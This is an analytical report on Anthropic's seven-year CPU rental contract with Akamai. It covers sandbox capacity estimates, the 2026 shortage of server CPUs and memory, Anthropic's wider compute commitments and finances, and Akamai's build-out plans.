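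Anthropic has said less about training. It runs the Terminal-Bench tests in a cluster of containers on Google's cloud, but its article on them is about evaluating finished models. Anthropic very likely also uses large numbers of containers for reinforcement learning, since Claude's coding ability would be hard to train without them. Anthropic doesn't mention Akamai in any of these descriptions, but Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, linked the September contract to agents. He told Reuters that companies would keep investing in infrastructure to support agents, as KSL reported.

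### A sizing example

To estimate how many servers all this would require, suppose that 100,000 agents each have a sandbox open at the same time. Each sandbox runs a tool a quarter of the time and uses half a core while doing so. The average is therefore 0.125 cores per sandbox, close to what Zheng and colleagues measured with Claude Haiku. Each server has 128 cores (256 vCPUs) and 1,024 GB of memory.

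The answer depends mainly on how much the sandboxes share. The table compares three arrangements and leaves out the small amount of capacity the server needs for itself.

| Arrangement | Sandboxes per server | Servers needed | Average processor load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sandbox has 4 vCPUs and 16 GB to itself | 64 | 1,563 | 6% |
| Sandboxes share processors, and each has 4 GB to itself | 256 | 391 | 25% |
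| Sandboxes share processors and memory, using 1 GB each on average, and the operator fills servers to 70% | 716 | 140 | 70% |

The agents do the same work in all three cases, but the most generous arrangement needs 11 times as many servers as the tightest. It is also the most reliable, because with 716 sandboxes on a server, many tests could start at once and slow one another down or use up the shared memory. The measurements of Claude Code's hosted machines do not show which arrangement Anthropic uses, since a virtual machine can appear to have 16 GB of memory when the server has reserved much less for it.

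The 8,000 sandboxes in the hypothetical training run would fit on 32 servers under the middle arrangement, so a single run of that size would hardly justify a contract with Akamai. However, real training environments may need much more computing power, and a large company trains several models and runs many experiments at once.

If a server of this kind cost $100,000, including its share of the networking, the $5.5 billion Akamai plans to spend would buy 55,000 of them. The price is a guess, and the memory shortage makes it especially uncertain. Those 55,000 servers could hold about 3.5 million sandboxes under the most generous arrangement, 14 million under the middle one and 39 million under the tightest. Doubling the price would halve all three numbers.

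Anthropic therefore seems to expect millions of agents to be working at once by 2028, unless it plans to use much of the capacity for heavier work. It also has to rent enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day. Data preparation and some training can wait until customers are asleep, so the servers that run agents could also do this work.

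## Why CPUs and memory became scarce in 2026

Server CPUs were easy to buy through most of the AI boom, but in 2026 they became hard to get, as did the memory used in the same machines. Anthropic signed the September contract during this shortage, which helps explain why it agreed to buy so much so far ahead.

### How demand for server CPUs recovered

In the first years of the boom, AI companies spent most of their money on training models and running chatbots, both of which need many GPUs and few CPUs. Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of connected processors, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and the GPUs cost far more. CPUs were only starting to get more attention in June 2026, when *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the change.

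Intel, long the largest maker of server CPUs, had gained little from the boom by the autumn of 2025. Its data center revenue for the third quarter was $4.1 billion, 1% less than a year earlier, according to Futurum Research's *Intel Q3 FY 2025* (2025). Its main rival, AMD, reported record server CPU revenue for the same quarter, but credited its data center growth to new GPUs as well as to customers it had won from competitors.

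A year later, the picture was very different:

| Data center revenue | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $4.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 78% |
| AMD | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | 97% |
| Nvidia (quarter ending in late October) | about $51 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% |

Intel's data center business grew at its fastest rate in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). AMD's figure includes GPUs, but its CPUs also sold very well. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that AMD's server sales to cloud providers and to other businesses both more than doubled. The company had expected growth of a little over 80%.

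GPUs have kept their lead over CPUs, however. Nvidia grew faster than Intel or AMD, so the two companies' combined data center revenue fell from about 16% of Nvidia's to about 15%. Spending on AI equipment of every kind roughly doubled, and CPU makers, which had missed much of the earlier growth, shared in this increase.

Nvidia's total includes some CPUs too. In November it announced cabinets filled with Vera, which Nvidia describes as its first fully custom data center CPU. Vera runs software written for processors based on designs from Arm, a British company that licenses its technology to many chipmakers. Intel and AMD use an older, incompatible standard, x86. Customers now have more suppliers to choose from, although some will have to adapt their software.

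AMD expects the growth to continue. In the summer it forecast that the world would spend about $220 billion on server CPUs in 2030, up from its estimate of just over $120 billion three months earlier (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*). The new forecast assumes growth of more than 50% a year, and AMD expects CPUs for agents to make up over half the market (李, *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU*).

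AMD's forecast of a $220 billion CPU market in 2030, growing 50% a year, implies a market of about $29 billion in 2025. AMD expects agents alone to account for at least $110 billion, almost four times that 2025 total. AMD sells these processors, so it benefits from a high forecast, and it nearly doubled its forecast in three months, so it can't have been very sure of the first one. It still expects the market for GPUs and other AI accelerators to be more than six times as large as the CPU market, reaching $1.4 trillion by 2030.

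### Short supply and rising prices

Intel could have sold more processors than it made. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave analysts three reasons in October. First, too few of the chips from one of Intel's newer manufacturing processes were usable, and each batch took too long. Second, the whole industry was short of advanced substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Third, an explosion that month at an Intel factory in Israel killed two workers and shut the plant, which will reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

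AMD has been less open about its supply limits. It designs its chips but pays other companies to manufacture them, so it has to compete for factory time. An analyst asked its chief executive, Lisa Su, whether AMD could sell more if it had more components. Kovar reported that Su said the company was working with suppliers to increase output, which suggests that it could sell more.

Prices rose with demand. Intel confirmed increases in July, and some of its Xeon server processors now cost over $1,000 more, according to *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Later that month, *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) described price jumps of more than 40%. Intel and AMD's deals with Chinese customers guaranteed a quantity of processors for about a year, and some ran for two years or longer, but none fixed the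 price. Suppliers had previously reserved such commitments for the scarcest parts, according to *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026).

By November, server makers were sometimes raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026). Financial companies paid anyway because the computing was worth the higher price to them. The cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory had tripled.

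Higher CPU prices alone cannot explain a tripling in server prices. Suppose a server used to cost $20,000, with $10,000 going to memory, $5,000 to CPUs and $5,000 to everything else. A 40% rise in CPU prices would add only $2,000. For the server to reach $60,000 with the other parts unchanged, its memory would have to cost $48,000, nearly five times as much as before. The real proportions vary, and server makers may have raised their margins, but memory must explain most of the increase.

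### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. GPUs for AI use a form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Ordinary servers, laptops and phones use simpler and cheaper DRAM modules. The three companies can use much of the same factory space to make either kind.

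Micron has estimated that a given amount of HBM needs about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary server memory. If a factory that processes 100 silicon wafers a week, all for ordinary memory, switches 20 of them to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 20%. Those 20 wafers now produce only a third as many gigabytes as before, so the factory's total output in gigabytes falls by about 13%. Manufacturers make the switch because AI companies pay enough for HBM to justify it.

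New factories would solve the shortage, but they take years to build. Meanwhile, prices rise until some buyers give up, and so far those have mostly been PC buyers. Tan said memory shortages had pushed up PC prices significantly. Intel's PC revenue fell by 5% in the third quarter, and the company expected it to fall another 20% in the fourth.

Intel expects the PC slump to last at least through the first half of 2027, and Tan tied its end to memory prices returning to normal. AMD is planning for PC unit sales to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. These PC forecasts imply that memory will stay expensive for much of 2027.

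Sandbox servers are especially exposed to the shortage because a sandbox keeps its memory while the agent waits for the model. AMD's new all-CPU cabinet, Helion, holds up to 144 processors, enough for nearly 74,000 vCPUs. To run sandboxes on a full cabinet with 4 GB of memory per vCPU, the proportion in Claude Code's hosted sandboxes, a provider would need about 295,000 GB, as much as in more than 18,000 laptops with 16 GB each.

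If Akamai bought 55,000 servers with 1,024 GB each for the September contract, as roughly estimated above, they would need as much memory as 3.5 million such laptops. Akamai has begun buying memory early for this reason. Riley reported that Anthropic signed a supply agreement for memory and storage with Micron in June and that Micron also invested in Anthropic, but did not connect the agreement with Akamai's servers.

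### Other large CPU purchases

A seven-year computing contract is not unusual for an AI company. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon's cloud business over seven years, mainly on Nvidia GPUs, with the option to expand to tens of millions of CPUs for its agents. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips over several years, including Grace CPUs, Vera's predecessor, for servers without GPUs.

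| Buyer and supplier | Date | Size | Role of CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over 7 years | An expansion alongside GPUs |
| Meta and Nvidia | February 2026 | Price not disclosed | One part of a larger purchase |
| Chinese companies, from Intel and AMD | Reported in July 2026 | Quantities set for about 1 year, sometimes 2 or more | The main purchase |
| Anthropic and Akamai | September 2026 | $11.6 billion over 7 years | The main purchase |

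OpenAI's contract with Amazon is more than three times as large as Anthropic's with Akamai, but OpenAI and Amazon did not say how much of the money was for CPUs. Anthropic's September contract stands out because it is mainly for CPUs and its price is public. The Chinese buyers are also buying CPUs, but their purchases cover much shorter periods, and they will own the chips, whereas Anthropic is renting complete machines.

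The contract is also large compared with the market, though not large enough to have caused the shortage. Akamai plans to spend $5.5 billion. If a quarter of that goes to CPUs, which is only a guess, Akamai will buy about $1.4 billion worth. That would equal 5% of server CPU sales in 2025, based on AMD's figures, and a smaller share of sales in 2026 and 2027, when Akamai will do much of its buying.

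### Are agents really the cause?

Intel, AMD and most of the trade press attribute the demand for CPUs to AI, and increasingly to agents. Companies also have to replace old servers, factories have struggled to make enough chips, and some customers may be ordering early in case the shortage gets worse. Any of these could raise prices or sales even without demand from agents.

Higher prices account for some of the revenue growth in 2026, and possibly a large part of it. If Intel's average price had risen by 40%, the figure James gives, its 78% growth in revenue would mean that it sold only about 27% more processors. With the same increase, a doubling of AMD's server revenue would mean that it sold about 43% more. These estimates are probably low, since many customers will have paid less than the full increase. Customers may also have chosen more powerful models, which raises the average price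 without any change in the price list.

Limited factory capacity explains why prices rose so much, and it began before sales surged. In October 2025, Intel said that demand already exceeded supply and would probably continue to do so into 2026, even though its data center revenue had just fallen. Production problems can make CPUs scarce when demand is growing modestly, but for Intel and AMD both to sell more, demand must also have grown.

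Replacement is a weaker explanation for the sudden change. Futurum Research reported that companies were already replacing old servers in the autumn of 2025, when Intel's data center revenue was flat. Companies also need fewer new processors than the old ones they replace. AMD's largest server CPU of 2021 had 64 cores, while the ones in the Helion cabinet have about 256, so a company could keep its existing capacity with a quarter as many. It might still spend a lot, because the new chips cost more, but replacement alone would not normally cause a shortage.

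The evidence on early ordering is indirect. A customer who agrees to take a year's supply without knowing the price must be quite worried about running out. An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel processors told Martin that very large cloud companies offer to take everything a supplier has. The executive had seen no shortage among ordinary business customers, whose orders server makers such as Dell plan for in advance. Su said AMD knows which data centers its GPUs will go to in 2027. That makes stockpiling of GPUs less likely but does not rule out stockpiling of CPUs. If customers have ordered too much, the clearest sign will be cancellations once supply improves.

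The best evidence that agents increased demand for CPUs comes from buyers. A company like Anthropic does not usually commit $11.6 billion to CPU capacity based on a chipmaker's forecast. Cloud providers added large amounts of AMD capacity for agents in the third quarter, according to Su. On 2 December AMD said that agents were spreading faster and more widely than it had expected, and listed isolated environments for agents among the uses of its CPUs, according to 东方财富网's *AMD预计2030年服务器CPU市场规模达2200亿美元 Agentic AI推动需求增长* (2026).

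Agents can also raise demand for CPUs even if the number of GPUs stays the same. The executive who spoke to Martin said data centers for agents need one CPU for each GPU. At that ratio, the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's cabinet would need 72 CPUs instead of 36. If the number of GPUs doubled at the same time, AI companies would need four times as many CPUs. The one-to-one ratio is only a rule of thumb.

AMD's sales to ordinary businesses more than doubled, but that growth is harder to attribute to agents, because the executive said these customers were not building data centers for agents. They may have been replacing old servers, adding other AI software or buying from AMD because Intel could not deliver. Some CPUs sold to AI companies also have little to do with agents. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD processors to manage its first custom AI chips, and it would need processors for that job even if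 the chips only ran chatbots.

AI as a whole is therefore a convincing explanation for the surge, and agents are probably the largest new part of it. Their share is unclear because neither Intel nor AMD reports sales for agents separately. Even the chipmakers seem to have been surprised by the demand. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* that AMD has criticized Nvidia, and to a lesser extent Arm, for presenting their CPUs as designed for agents, and that Nvidia answered that it would be "absurd" to think it had foreseen the demand while developing Vera.

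### Buying seven years ahead

A long contract guarantees Anthropic a supply of computing. A supplier that expects seven years of revenue can order processors and memory early and in bulk, and can lease data center space that a monthly customer would not justify. The contract also protects Anthropic from most increases in rental prices.

The contract's price adjustment still leaves Anthropic with some risk. If the roughly $1.65 billion of components still unordered in November became 45% more expensive, the largest increase that Ferreira reported for servers, the extra cost would be about $740 million, or 6% of Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic would be much worse off if it had to rent the whole amount at each year's market price.

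However, Akamai does not expect to begin service until late 2027, so the contract won't help Anthropic during the worst of the current shortage. Supply may have improved by then. Intel raised $20 billion by selling shares in August, partly to expand its factories, and server makers plan to ship Nvidia's Vera cabinets from early 2027. But Akamai is buying much of its equipment at 2026 prices, and Anthropic will be paying for it into the 2030s.

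The table below roughly compares the cost of the contract with the cost of renting the same computing capacity one year at a time, assuming both cost $1.66 billion in the first year.

| Change in the market price each year | Cost of renting yearly for 7 years | Result of the long contract |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | $15.7 billion | Saves $4.1 billion |
| Stays the same | $11.6 billion | No difference |
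| Falls by 10% | $8.6 billion | Costs $3.0 billion extra |
| Falls by 20% | $6.5 billion | Costs $5.1 billion extra |

Computing prices are more likely to fall than rise over seven years, as they usually have in the past. They can fall because a shortage ends or because newer processors do more work for the same money. Nvidia reports that its Vera CPU does 2.4 times as much work per watt as existing products, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). Nvidia ran that test itself, using software that simulates the flow of liquids and gases. The gain for sandboxes could be much smaller, because a faster processor doesn't reduce the memory they use.

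Anthropic could also need fewer servers than it expected, for example if it fits more sandboxes onto each one. The further $9 billion is uncommitted, so any loss is limited to the first $11.6 billion.

Even an expensive contract could be worthwhile if Anthropic would otherwise run short of CPUs. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends almost $18 billion a year on computing, probably most of it on GPUs and similar chips. If a CPU shortage left a tenth of that capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.8 billion a year, slightly more than its average annual payment to Akamai. A tenth is a guess, and much of Anthropic's computing does not involve agents. But Anthropic will probably be spending far more on computing by 2028, so a smaller idle fraction would justify the contract's cost.

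## Where the contract fits in Anthropic's computing supply

Anthropic has promised far more money for AI chips than for Akamai's CPUs. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The September contract equals about 1.3% of that total, and the May and September contracts together equal about 1.5%.

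The total comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, which the company filed on 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the suppliers' own filings and found no mention of Akamai in the 10 November version. The total presumably includes the September contract, because the companies had already signed it.

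### Minimums, upper limits and conditions

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three large cloud companies. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity idle, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes that company the difference. It can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

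By contrast, the SpaceX figure of $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic agreed to spend by 2029, and either company can leave the agreement on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The arrangement began in May with more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, and later expanded to a second site, Verdict reported.

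Other agreements depend on events that have yet to happen. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the total in the 2 November version at $895.4 billion, including about $213.8 billion from agreements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding money or a site. Nscale only has to make its best efforts to obtain financing. Nearly all of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

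Details of the smaller deals come mostly from the press. *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) places Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia, and *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) gives its power as 460 megawatts. *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026) covers the Lambda deal, and *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the Volta deal. The Rum Group figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, cited in The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group*.

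Anthropic is also leasing chips for its own data centers, which partners will build and manage. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion. The $50 billion that Anthropic announced in November 2025 for an earlier project with Fluidstack, a data center developer, is harder to compare because it was a planned investment in US sites, not a price Anthropic had agreed to pay Fluidstack.

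| Supplier | Date | Amount or power | Length | Chips | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026, later amended | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Google's TPUs | Minimum |
| Google and others, extra capacity | Disclosed October 2026 | $125–150 billion | Delivery 2028–2031 | Google's TPUs | Estimate |
| Partners in Anthropic's own data centers | From about September 2026 | $125.2 billion | 5 years | AI chips | Leases |
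| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | Upper limit |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Amazon's Trainium | Minimum |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Announced plan |
| Nscale | August 2026 | $45 billion, 460 megawatts | 6 years | AI chips | Depends on financing |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | GPUs | Minimum |
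| Lambda | Reported by 1 September 2026 | $35 billion | 6 years | AI chips | Depends on a lease |
| Rum Group | September 2026 | $13.7 billion | 6 years | Nvidia GPUs | Press report |
| **Akamai, September contract** | September 2026 | $11.6 billion | 7 years | CPUs | Committed, if Akamai delivers |
| Volta | August 2026 | $10 billion | 6 years | AI chips | Press report |
| Akamai, May contract | May 2026 | $1.8 billion | 7 years | Undisclosed | Committed |

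Adding the rows would not give a meaningful total, because some are minimums, others are upper limits, and some may overlap. For example, Anthropic leaves the estimate for extra TPU capacity out of its table of obligations. The overall total rose by $5.5 billion between the two November versions of the prospectus, so Anthropic was apparently still signing or enlarging agreements that month.

### What the September contract adds

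The September contract is the only large agreement in the table that is expressly for CPUs. Anthropic can probably rent some CPUs under its agreements with the big cloud companies, but it signed those mainly to get AI chips.

Akamai also differs from the other small suppliers because it has a large existing business. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Its commitment to Akamai is 39% of Akamai's revenue, and its commitment to Google is about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic is therefore a large enough customer to get a lot of Akamai's attention, and Akamai still has revenue from other customers if construction runs late.

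### Why not Amazon, Google or Microsoft?

All three companies rent out CPUs, and Anthropic already runs its Terminal-Bench tests on Google's cloud. It could have asked them for the rest.

The documented reasons for seeking other suppliers concern computing in general. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. It also warns that they could learn about its business from what it buys and use that knowledge against it. Akamai does not compete with Claude, so neither warning applies strongly to it.

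The other likely reasons are inferences. Server CPUs were scarce in 2026, and the big cloud providers wanted them for their own customers, so they may not have been able to promise Anthropic enough for 2028. Akamai had a small cloud business to build up, so it may also have offered a better price. It added a warrant, which the larger providers had little reason to offer.

Sandboxes can run far from the model without slowing its work much. If each exchange between the model and a sandbox took an extra 50 milliseconds, a coding task with 37 rounds would take less than two seconds longer, and such tasks often last several minutes. Sandboxes don't have to be close together like GPUs that train a model and constantly exchange data, so a CPU contract is one of the easier things to give to a new supplier.

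If CPU rental counts toward Anthropic's minimum payments to the big clouds, renting from them instead of Akamai would still have had the advantage of helping it meet those minimums. That matters only if Anthropic expects to spend less than the minimums, and in 2026 it had less computing than it needed.

### Can Anthropic afford $1.7 billion a year?

Anthropic can easily afford the $1.7 billion at its current revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about $68 billion a year at that rate, so $1.7 billion is roughly nine days of revenue.

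Computing cost $9.9 billion in the same quarter, more than in the entire first half of the year. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The prospectus attributes the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term commitments, at a much higher price than Anthropic pays under multi-year ones. About half of the quarter's computing bill was therefore at the higher rate. This is good evidence for buying ahead, though the short-term computing was probably GPUs. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX almost exactly $5.0 billion in those three months.

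The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but this has little to do with Anthropic's ability to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's rising value had increased the accounting value of notes that convert into its shares. Cash flow for the half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The combined $211 billion would pay for the September contract 18 times over.

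Akamai is one of several companies Anthropic has to pay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, that averages about $117 billion a year. Akamai's $1.7 billion would be about 1.5% of that annual average, so whether Anthropic can pay Akamai depends almost entirely on whether it can pay the other companies.

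### If growth slowed

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed multiyear minimums.

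Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated revenue for the next four quarters in two cases, one in which growth slows further and one in which it continues at the third quarter's pace. The table adds a third case, in which growth stops. It subtracts from each total the $70.7 billion of obligations and about $23 billion for all other costs, which assumes those costs continue at the third-quarter rate, excluding the donation charge.

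| Growth after September 2026 | Revenue over 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | $67.8 billion | $26 billion short |
| Slows further | $81.7 billion | $12 billion short |
| Continues at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $100 billion left over |

Anthropic could cover either shortfall from its savings. In the third case, it would surely buy more computing than it has committed to, so the surplus is overestimated.

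The risk of running out of money comes later, as the obligations grow. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, other costs did not change and every agreement went ahead, the $211 billion would run out in the first half of 2030. Cancelling the Akamai contract would delay this by about two weeks.

Some outside financing might be unavailable when Anthropic needs it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Zinner reported.

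Anthropic would probably cut its spending at SpaceX first. SpaceX's capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered, so 17 days of it will cost as much as a year of Akamai's. Anthropic can also leave SpaceX on short notice. Many of the conditional agreements might lapse on their own, because lenders would hesitate to finance a data center for a customer that had stopped growing.

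The Akamai contract would be harder to exit, because Anthropic has no reported right to leave just because it needs fewer processors. Anthropic could decline the further $9 billion, use idle servers for training or data preparation, or ask Akamai to renegotiate. Defaulting would badly hurt Akamai while saving Anthropic little money.

In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic plans for this risk by basing its commitments on a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects growth to exceed about nine times in ten. Its obligations have become much larger since then, and outsiders can't tell how cautious those obligations are without knowing the forecasts behind them.

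### Many suppliers or few

The best argument for using many suppliers is availability, because Anthropic needs more computing than any one company could easily build for it in time. In May, IDC (2026) judged that the market for Nvidia capacity did not fully meet the needs of the largest AI developers. Buildings and chips also arrive late, and a delay at one supplier does less damage when there are a dozen.

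Having several suppliers should also give Anthropic bargaining power, but its contracts limit this. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the service, so it can't credibly threaten to leave Amazon before 2036. It can still make suppliers compete for its next purchase, such as the $9 billion expansion with Akamai.

Independence is more complicated because Google and Amazon are Anthropic's rivals but also own large stakes in it. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so it would lose a great deal by withholding computing from Anthropic. The risk in the prospectus is real, but these shareholdings make deliberate mistreatment less likely than a shortage in which every customer gets less.

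The main drawback of using many suppliers is complexity. Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs each need software tuned to them, and Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns work among them. CPUs add much less complexity, at least if Akamai buys them from Intel or AMD.

Using more suppliers can also mean relying on weaker ones. Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some providers need outside financing to buy chips, and that if they can't get that financing, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Akamai is safer than a startup, but it still has to find $5.5 billion. Having a dozen suppliers protects Anthropic if one of them fails, but not if demand falls, because each long contract adds fixed payments.

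Each additional site also gives attackers another target and gives more outside staff access to the machines. The risk is probably narrower under the September contract than under a GPU contract, because a server that only runs sandboxes doesn't need a copy of Claude that a thief could steal. But the server would hold customers' files and code while Claude worked on them, and Anthropic would have to rely on Akamai to protect the buildings and hardware.

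## How Akamai will build the capacity

By early November 2026, Akamai had contracted for all the data center space and power the September contract requires and had secured about 70% of the components, as Lincoln reported. The finished service is about a year away.

| Stage | Secured by November 2026 | Not public or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power | All of it, under contract | Locations and opening dates |
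| Processors | Some or all, within the 70% | Maker, model and number |
| Memory | Some or all, including an order of up to about $1.7 billion | How much has arrived |
| Assembly | An existing manufacturer, Jabil | Schedule, and whether Jabil will build every server |
| Networking | Some or all, within the 70% | Suppliers and design |
| Testing | Nothing reported | All of it |
| Handover to Anthropic | Nothing | First service in late 2027 |

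### From an empty room to a working server

After Akamai signs a contract for data center space, the landlord may still have to finish the building, connect it to the grid or install cooling, and Akamai can't speed that work up much.

The project probably needs far less power than the large GPU sites. If Akamai bought roughly 55,000 servers, as estimated earlier, and each drew about 1 kilowatt, they would need about 55 megawatts, or perhaps 70 with cooling. SpaceX's first agreement with Anthropic covered more than 300 megawatts at a single site. Akamai can also spread its servers across several buildings, because sandboxes on different servers rarely need to exchange data.

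McGowan gave a single figure, 70%, for all the parts, so it is unclear which parts are missing or how many servers Akamai could finish. Each server needs a processor, memory, storage, a power supply and a network connection, so a shortage of any one limits the total. With all the memory but only half the processors, Akamai could finish half the servers. If Akamai bought the scarcest parts first, as its early memory purchases suggest, the remaining 30% may be fairly easy to get.

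Jabil, a US company that builds electronics for other companies, has been Akamai's contract manufacturer under a 2019 agreement, according to StockStory's *Why Jabil (JBL) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2026). Akamai therefore doesn't have to find and train a new manufacturer during a shortage. But the scale of the work is unusual for Akamai, which would have to bring about 140 servers into service every day to install 55,000 between the start of December 2027 and the end of 2028.

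Each group of servers also needs switches, cables and fast links to the data centers where Claude runs. Operators normally run new machines at full load for a while before customers use them, because faulty parts often fail early. Anthropic will presumably run its own checks too, especially of how well the sandboxes are isolated. Anthropic's payments depend on delivery, so an installed server that fails these checks would cost Akamai money without earning any.

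### What the $5.5 billion covers

According to Novaknown, the estimated $5.5 billion of capital expenditure covers servers, memory, networking equipment and the surrounding infrastructure, though Akamai has not published a breakdown. Rent and electricity are probably extra, because a company that leases space normally pays for them as running costs. It is unclear whether the estimate includes replacements for servers that wear out before the contract ends in the mid-2030s.

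About $1.7 billion of the spending falls in 2026, well before Anthropic can use any of the servers. Nordqvist reported that Akamai added this sum to its capital budget for the year to secure and buy critical components early, including memory. Akamai will probably spend most of the remaining $3.8 billion or so in 2027 and 2028.

The early purchases fall almost entirely in the fourth quarter. Akamai's capital expenditure across all its businesses was $464 million in the third quarter, and it expects to spend $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion in the fourth. The $5.5 billion could still change, because as of November Akamai had not ordered some of the components. The contract's price adjustment would pass at least part of any increase on to Anthropic.

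### Two sums of $1.7 billion

On the same day, Akamai also disclosed that it had authorized Jabil to buy about $1.7 billion of memory on its behalf, which Akamai must pay for on receipt. Novaknown introduces this purchase with the word "separately", which suggests that it is on top of a similar increase in Akamai's 2026 budget, for a total of $3.4 billion. StockStory gives both figures without relating them, and Nordqvist mentions only the budget increase. None of the three quotes a passage from Akamai's filing that shows whether the increase includes the memory.

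Akamai's 2026 budget suggests that the $1.7 billion should be counted only once. After the first quarter, Akamai planned capital expenditure of 40% to 42% of revenue, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, a summary of the company's results. That is $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion on revenue of about $4.5 billion. Adding $1.7 billion once gives $3.5 billion to $3.6 billion, which is within Akamai's November forecast of $3.5 billion to $3.7 billion. Adding it twice would give more than $5 billion.

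So the 2026 budget can cover only one of the two sums. Either they are largely the same money, or Akamai expects to receive and pay for most of Jabil's memory after 2026. The first explanation seems more likely, because the amounts match and both involve buying memory early. The overlap is probably not exact, since the budget increase also covers other components. Some of the memory may arrive in 2027, and Akamai may use some of it for other customers.

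However, one calculation weakly suggests that the two sums are separate. If McGowan's 70% is a share of the whole $5.5 billion, Akamai has secured about $3.9 billion worth of equipment, which is closer to $3.4 billion than to $1.7 billion. The evidence is weak because a company can secure parts by ordering them long before it pays.

Akamai bears the cost of memory it doesn't use, including storage and disposal. A manufacturer would be unlikely to buy $1.7 billion of parts so early without a customer's promise to pay for them. The price adjustment would not offset these costs because it excludes components already ordered. No account of the filing mentions an obligation for Anthropic to take over unused parts.

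The loss would probably be much less than $1.7 billion, because ordinary server memory is easy to sell or use elsewhere while it fits current processors. If Akamai had to sell all of it after prices fell 40%, it would lose $680 million, about 15% of its 2026 revenue. It could lose more if Anthropic left because of an outage while other AI companies were also cutting back, since memory would then be cheap and new customers hard to find.

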